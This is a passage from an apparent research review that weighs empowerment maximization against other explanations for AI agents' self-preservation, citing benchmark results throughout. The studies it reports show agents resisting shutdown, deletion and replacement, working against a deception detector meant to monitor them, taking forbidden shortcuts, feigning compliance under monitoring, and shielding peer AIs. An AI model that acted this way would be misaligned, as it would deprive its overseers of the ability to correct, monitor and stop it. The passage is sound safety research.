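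| Pressure | High setting | Lowered setting | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Permanent deletion with no copy | Restricted mode, data kept | −12 |
| Stochasticity | The fallback will probably fail to do the agent's work | The work is covered without the agent | −8 |
| Action route | The agent must carry out the step | The step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8 |
| Autonomy | The agent gets only a goal | The human asks for each check in turn | −7 |
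| Principal Risk Acceptance | The human accepts the harm the agent found | The human puts the people at risk first | −7 |
| Realism | Plain description of consequences | Exaggerated description | −6 |
| AI Value | Nothing else comes close to the agent | A better successor is available | −5 (not significant) |
| Social Cost | Nobody will see what the agent did | An outside reviewer gets the full log | −4 (not significant) |

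### Restriction instead of deletion

The largest change in the table fits the expected ranking. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when they faced a restricted mode. Unlike a deleted agent, a restricted one can still act, as the grid agent could in the sealed room. The reasons agents gave changed accordingly. The share of episodes in which an agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%.

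Models differed widely around this average. The rate of blocked outcomes fell by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 12 scenarios follow the same basic plot, so the effect may differ for other kinds of decision.

Several other rows make little sense if the agent is maximizing empowerment. Adding a reliable fallback for the agent's work lowered the rate by eight points, and varying the human's attitude to people at risk lowered it by seven, though neither changes what the agent can do once it is off.

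*SurvAIval* also includes pairs of scenarios that present the same decision but change who or what it would harm. In one pair, the human asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents showed self-preservation in 10% of these episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An empowerment maximizer would resist its own deletion with or without the notes. In another pair, agents protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

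### Giving up access or compute

Across the 46 base scenarios, agents showed self-preservation most often when the human asked them to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of those episodes. This type of decision had the highest rate, or tied for it, in 13 of the 15 models. Requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types. This looks like the reverse of the expected ranking, since an agent that loses some of its access can usually still do something.

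The size of the loss cannot explain this result. As with the sealed room, the highest risk of shutdown that a maximizer accepts to avoid a loss equals the share of its empowerment, in bits, that it would otherwise lose. That share is 100% for a permanent shutdown and smaller for a partial loss of access. So if resisting carries the same risk in both cases, a maximizer with an accurate model never resists a partial loss of access more readily than a permanent shutdown.

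However, the risks and other circumstances were probably not equal. The comparison of deletion with restriction changed the consequence within the same 12 scenarios, but each type of decision has its own scenarios, with different jobs and tools. The base scenarios set the stakes high, so giving up access could also bring severe consequences for the agent. An agent may also need its access to finish its work, and so have a reason to resist that is unrelated to empowerment. The 69% is therefore evidence against a simple ranking by lost options, but it does not show that agents would rather be deleted than restricted.

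### Being watched

In *SurvAIval*, telling agents that an outside reviewer would receive the full log lowered the rate of blocked outcomes by four points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of nine points to a rise of one. This is compatible with the indifference expected of an empowerment maximizer, but it measures whether expecting a reviewer changes how agents respond to some other restriction, so it does not show whether they object to the reviewer.

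In one paired comparison, agents labelled transcripts for training a deception detector. They worked against the detector in 21% of episodes when it would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. They were apparently not indifferent to being monitored. A maximizer might do the same if it expected the detector to lead to interventions, and the comparison does not rule out this explanation.

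Other studies also do not separate the effect of being watched from the effect of what the observer might do. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models feigned compliance only when they expected monitoring. An empowerment maximizer would also behave better in front of an overseer who could stop it. By contrast, *SurvAIval* cites an experiment in which one model schemed more often after learning that the user would read its work.

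*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. One version of each task added monitoring. In the unmonitored baseline, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, so monitoring could have lowered the rate by at most two percentage points.

### Pauses, deletion and replacement

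An empowerment maximizer with a long enough horizon would accept a short pause much more readily than deletion. The nearest comparison comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), which uses a test devised by the research group Palisade Research. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems until it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, the model complied in all 1,000 episodes. It also complied in all 1,000 when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

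Because compliance was complete in both cases, the experiment could not detect a preference between the two. It shows only that a clear instruction outweighed any such preference. *SurvAIval* cites a different study in which models that already showed resistance showed modestly more of it when told they would never run again.

In *Instrumental Choices*, threatening the agent's existence lowered the rate of shortcuts by 0.5 points. This is only weak evidence against an aversion to deletion, because most of the shortcuts, such as moving money between budgets, would have helped with the task but would not have kept the agent running.

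Replacement raises the earlier question of whether a successor counts as part of the agent. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to decide 1,000 software upgrades twice, once as the installed system and once as its proposed replacement. They counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. Most models did so in more than 40% of cases.

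When the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the installed model, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% for one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7% for its reasoning variant. An agent whose boundary included its successor would also object less to replacement. However, the reasoning variant's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, and the models only gave recommendations. A model that argued for whichever role it was given would produce the same inconsistency.

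### Empowerment measured in language-model agents

Researchers can estimate how much empowerment an agent has instead of inferring a ranking from its resistance. Song and colleagues did this for language-model agents in two text games, Gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and in two more realistic settings, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They measured effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour transmits.

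The EELMA estimator converts the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers, so it can treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as nearly the same state. Simple counting would treat them as different. EELMA learns one score for how well the present observation predicts a later one, and another for how well the observation and the action together predict it. The difference estimates how much the action adds to the prediction.

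In the text games, Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly, and the two methods ranked states in much the same order. Agents enclosed by fixed boxes scored very low, agents with an open route scored higher, and agents enclosed by movable boxes scored highest. This matches the earlier calculations in which movable contents could raise empowerment more than walls reduced it.

Models with higher empowerment scores usually performed better on tasks. In three of WebArena's four areas, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, although Song and colleagues compared only four models. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, possibly because success there depended on reasoning about prices.

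In the retail part of τ-bench, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones. They invented many invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they got back raised their scores without helping them with the task. An empowerment maximizer could value such error messages as much as useful results.

Song and colleagues also looked for the moments with the highest scores. They changed the administration site of a WebArena shop so that agents had to find the login details and enter them. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, while entering invalid ones scored −0.09 (the estimate can be negative, though the true value cannot). The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username gives no access without the password.

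A high score at login does not show that an agent wanted access, because the tasks required logging in and an agent that cared only about its task would have done so too. An agent could also score highly throughout a job and then shut down as soon as someone asked. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent seeks power.

### Finishing the task

The simplest rival explanation is that agents resist restrictions because they want to finish their work, and *Instrumental Choices* supports it. The number of runs in which agents took the forbidden shortcut rose from 4 to 37 out of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Stressing that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the task. An audit found 83 cases in which an agent had clearly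 taken a shortcut for the sake of the task, and in 78 of them the agent linked the shortcut to the task in its own messages.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested the same explanation by inserting direct requests to stop into recorded software work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, and the models could check whether a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets of recordings. The stated reason was that the task came first in 12% to 26% of these failures, and that the work was nearly finished in another 5% to 14%. Other responses called the request suspicious or gave no reason.

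Non-compliance was lowest when agents were told that the task had been cancelled. This is consistent with agents wanting to finish the task, but the request did not tell them to terminate, so agents that wanted to keep running also had less reason to object. Tests using recordings of real developers' sessions allow a more informative comparison. Agents failed to comply with a plain request to stop working in 2.7% of these tests, but with an overseer's emergency order to terminate in only 0.4%. If agents ranked restrictions by the options they would lose, they should have resisted termination more, although the emergency order also carried more authority.

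Task completion does not fully explain agents' self-preservation. In *SurvAIval*, agents that showed self-preservation cited their own fate in 37% of cases and the task in 30%. In one pair of scenarios, agents took the same knowledge test. They showed self-preservation in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. *ShutdownMod* tested only goals given in agents' instructions, so we cannot infer from its low rates how an agent would defend a goal acquired in training.

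### The wording of instructions

Resistance can also arise because an agent does not know which instruction takes priority. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the step that would shut it down in 7% of episodes when it had no advance instruction about shutdown. An instruction to allow shutdown raised this to 84%, and a statement that shutdown took priority over everything else raised it to 100%. In Palisade Research's experiments, clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. In tests by Migliarini and colleagues, telling the Qwen model with a rate of 76.6% to accept replacement lowered that rate to 32.1%.

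A critic replied to Google DeepMind that an agent may recognize that staying switched on would help with almost any goal and still give more weight to an explicit order. In that case, better wording would hide the motive without removing it. One of the researchers answered that instruction-following and a goal of finishing the assigned task are enough to explain the results.

The version of the experiment that best tests for empowerment maximization is the one in which shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. The researchers used the original, less explicit instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 episodes. An empowerment maximizer that took the shutdown to be real would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before. But Gemini may not have taken it to be real. In a third of the earlier episodes in which it did not comply immediately, it had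 raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

### Imitation of human text

Language models learn from text written by people, who usually do not want to die and often protect one another. An agent could reproduce that pattern without comparing its options. A press report, *New Research Reveals AI Models Refuse to Kill Each Other*, attributes a similar view to Yujin Potter and Dawn Song, two of the researchers who studied how models protect each other from shutdown. *SurvAIval* describes a possible case of role-play, in which Qwen3.8-27B kept referring to its assigned goal in its reasoning. The model called the situation a test in 98% of the episodes for which its reasoning was available, but still showed self-preservation in 48% of them.

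Protecting someone else is hard to explain as an attempt to maximize one's own empowerment, unless the other agent is useful or belongs to the same boundary. Potter and colleagues found that all eight models they tested acted to protect another AI agent, even one they recognized as uncooperative. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication with five of these models, confirmed that they protected cooperative peers more strongly. Its extension with four models replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low rating, and found no significant difference in how often the models intervened. Either imitation of human loyalty or a general reluctance to harm others would produce this result, and the replication did not test which was at work.
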